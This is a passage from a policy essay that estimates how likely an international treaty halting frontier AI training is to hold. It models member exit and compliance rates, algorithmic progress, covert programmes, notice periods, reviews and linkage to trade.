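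The chance that all five states comply depends heavily on how likely each is to violate the agreement. If each had a 6 per cent chance of violating it, the chance that all five comply would be 73 per cent, but at 41 per cent it would be only 7 per cent. The more recent estimate that allies fulfil about two-thirds of their commitments gives 13 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all five comply, each would have to be about 98 per cent reliable.

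Combining the risk of withdrawal during the waiting period with the risk of noncompliance at activation lowers the chance of success. With a 1 per cent yearly exit rate and 74.5 per cent compliance, the chance that all five states stay for ten years and then stop training is about 14 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent exit rate and 94 per cent compliance, it is 70 per cent. This range is too wide for a confident forecast, but the calculation does show that a conditional halt needs much more reliable members than the average alliance has had.

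Independence is a doubtful assumption, since each government would be watching the others. If all five always acted alike, the chance that all comply would be 74.5 per cent rather than 23. Inspections could raise the chance towards 74.5 per cent by letting each state see that the others had stopped. But the chance could also fall below 23 per cent if a government decided to continue because the others had stopped, which would leave it alone at the frontier.

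Wartime commitments may also be harder to keep than a commitment to halt, because an adversary can choose when to start a war but not when a safety test produces a dangerous result. Stopping a training run also risks far fewer lives than joining a war.

On the other hand, governments could easily dispute whether an AI system had become too dangerous, whereas it is usually clear when a war has started. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from the UK's AI safety institute that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model able to answer biology questions can't necessarily help an amateur build a biological weapon. A government that wanted to continue training could accept the treaty, deny that its model had met the trigger and claim to be complying. The trigger would be harder to deny if members had agreed on the test and threshold beforehand.

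The calculation also depends on how a halt is triggered. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, only the model that fails its audit has to stop, so only the state where it is being developed must act. If the chance of compliance with each order were 74.5 per cent, the chance of compliance with three in a row would be 41 per cent. However, that state's rivals could continue with models that had passed, which could make it less willing to comply than if everyone had to stop together.

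### Pressures that a long halt would create

A ten-year halt would span two or three American presidential elections. Changes of government have generally been weak predictors of exit in democracies, but new presidents took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement. A halt that rested on one president's authority would be especially vulnerable to withdrawal by a successor.

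Public opinion currently offers some protection against withdrawal. An October 2026 poll quoted in the blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans, including a majority in every party, think AI is developing too fast, and only 8 per cent think it is too slow. But people who dislike the pace of AI may not support a complete halt, and support could drop once voters felt the drawbacks.

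A change of leader in China might endanger the treaty more than an American election would. Non-democracies were nearly four times as likely to violate an alliance under a leader with a new base of support. Xi Jinping, born in 1953, would be in his eighties by the end of a ten-year halt. If a new leadership raised China's rate from 1 to 4 per cent a year for the last five years, the chance of all five states staying in would fall from 61 to 52 per cent.

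States would also give up more by staying in a halt if AI algorithms kept improving, since a state that left could train a more capable system with the same chips. Scher and colleagues point out that advances in AI come from better algorithms as well as more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times.

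Many near-frontier models of 2025 needed only slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, the limit in MIRI's draft. Suppose the best model when the halt begins needs 10^26 operations, a hundred times that limit. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a run within the limit could match that model after about two and a half years. If it improved threefold a year, this would take a little over four years.

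Members would then have to lower the limit or accept that the halt no longer stopped much. Lowering it would mean more intrusive inspections. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. To keep the same protection, that allowance would have to shrink to less than one chip after three years of threefold annual progress, or two years of sixfold annual progress. Inspectors would then have to control single chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

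MIRI's draft bans research on better algorithms for this reason. A ban would probably slow progress considerably, so the sixfold rate is mainly a warning about a halt that limits only computing power. But research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to track many of them. They concede that a small project with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

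Frequent claims nearly doubled the rate at which states renegotiated investment treaties. If growing burdens doubled each state's annual exit rate from 1 to 2 per cent halfway through a ten-year halt, the chance that all five states would stay would drop to 47 per cent. Evidence from trade and whaling suggests that states would be less likely to leave if the agreement gave them lawful relief from these burdens. MIRI's draft provides some by letting members keep using existing AI and develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

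Fear of a rival's lead could matter more than elections or cost. According to Finke, American models are around seven months ahead of China's, so either country could change the balance quickly by training while the other waited. PauseAI, a campaign group, argues that countries won't give up their competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. When Anthropic suggested a global pause in June 2026, it similarly warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead (*Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, The Straits Times, 2026).

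A treaty that binds both countries removes this problem only while each believes the other is complying. A false alarm could be enough to make a state withdraw, because waiting for proof would be risky for the state that was behind.

Members would also fear countries outside the treaty, as the states that left the landmine and cluster munitions conventions feared Russia. Scher and colleagues think that if the US and China halted without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. Members would then face this problem well before even Finke's five-year term ended.

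### How a halt might differ from earlier treaties

Shared danger could make a halt much more stable than past treaties. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that believed this would gain nothing by leaving, even if a rival cheated, because winning the race would not protect it. The withdrawal rate for a pivotal state might then be closer to that of the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, which lost one member in about 28,000 membership-years.

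The argument depends on what governments believe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) acknowledges that AI has benefits and that states don't want to fall behind their rivals. A leader who thought superintelligence was dangerous only in careless hands would still want to build it first. Any government that signed would presumably be more worried than governments are now. That is a reason to expect a lower exit rate, but only while the worry lasted.

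A successful halt could weaken that belief. If ten years passed without a disaster, some leaders would conclude that there had never been much danger. Finke warns that an absence of AI incidents during a halt would be poor evidence that unrestricted development was safe, but new leaders who had not taken part in the decision might still find it persuasive.

Low exit rates can also hide secret violations. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but as Finke notes, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it. Suppose that each year, each of five states had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving openly and a separate 1 per cent chance of starting a secret training programme. The chance that no state did either in ten years would be 58 per cent, compared with a 95 per cent chance that none left openly.

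Secret training is especially plausible under MIRI's terms, because a state that gives notice of withdrawal has to surrender its chips. Strict exit conditions could therefore keep every state in a treaty that fails to stop training. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. To make secrecy harder, their draft allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

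Open exits from a halt may also be more common than the treaty record suggests. States may never have accepted a treaty this demanding, so the agreements in the data are probably easier to keep. The penalties that normally discourage exit could be weaker too. Finke assumes that reputation would be the main reason to comply, but points out that a good reputation is worth less if a country with advanced AI no longer gains much from trade with countries that lack it.

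### Notice periods, review dates and linkage

MIRI's 12-month notice period gives the remaining members time to remove the departing state's chips, while Finke's four-month period lets members respond to an outsider before it overtakes them. A treaty could require 12 months' notice but allow four if its inspectors confirmed that a non-member was building a frontier data centre. But rival governments would then have to trust the same inspectors during a crisis.

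At the International Criminal Court, notice periods helped mainly by giving new governments or courts time to cancel an exit. American presidential terms last 48 months, so a randomly timed 12-month notice period has a one in four chance of including the start of a new term, compared with one in twelve for a four-month period. But governments choose when to give notice, and a president who gave it in the first year in office would face no presidential election before the exit took effect with either period.

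A notice period provides little security if the departing state keeps its chips, because the state could prepare a training run during that period and start it the day its withdrawal took effect. The United States tested a new missile sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could break out quickly with existing chips, and that breakout might take a decade or more if members had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. Removing the capability therefore matters more than lengthening the notice period, but it would also require states to give up more when they join.

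Regular reviews would let members adjust the treaty without leaving it. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, though its technical body can change detailed definitions in between. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would have members reconsider the computing limit at least once a year, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A yearly review seems safer, because in three years algorithms would become 27 times as efficient if their efficiency tripled each year, and 216 times as efficient if it grew sixfold each year.

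The outcome of a failed review matters as much as the review's date. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty continues unless its members change it, while under Finke's, the members must agree to continue. If five states each have a 1 per cent yearly exit rate, the chance that all five stay for ten years is 61 per cent. It falls to 47 per cent if each state also has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to renew after five years. To make up for that loss, the renewal date would have to roughly halve the yearly exit rate for all ten years.

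Governments may accept a deeper commitment if they know it will end, as coffee exporters accepted quotas under fixed-term agreements. Some states might sign only if the treaty has an end date. But Finke points out that developers could spend the final years preparing to expand, and that companies would know when to lobby for the limits to end. A treaty that continues by default would not need to be renewed, but its limit could become obsolete if members can't agree to update it.

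Linkage means tying the halt to other benefits that a state would lose by leaving. Alliances that also covered trade or other non-military matters were violated at a 62 per cent lower rate. If linkage had the same effect on a halt, a 1 per cent yearly chance of each state leaving would fall to 0.38 per cent, and the chance of keeping all five states in for ten years would rise from 61 to 83 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because friendly states are more likely to make such agreements.

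Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These incentives would do more to attract countries that depend on foreign AI than to restrain the United States or China, which can build their own.

For those two, the halt would probably have to be linked to trade or military security. They are already discussing AI, tariffs and military communications together, but at their September summit they extended their trade truce by only two months. A halt tied to such an unstable relationship could collapse over a tariff or rare earths dispute unrelated to AI. Linking the halt to other benefits is more likely to help if those benefits are durable and members can settle a trade dispute without suspending the halt.
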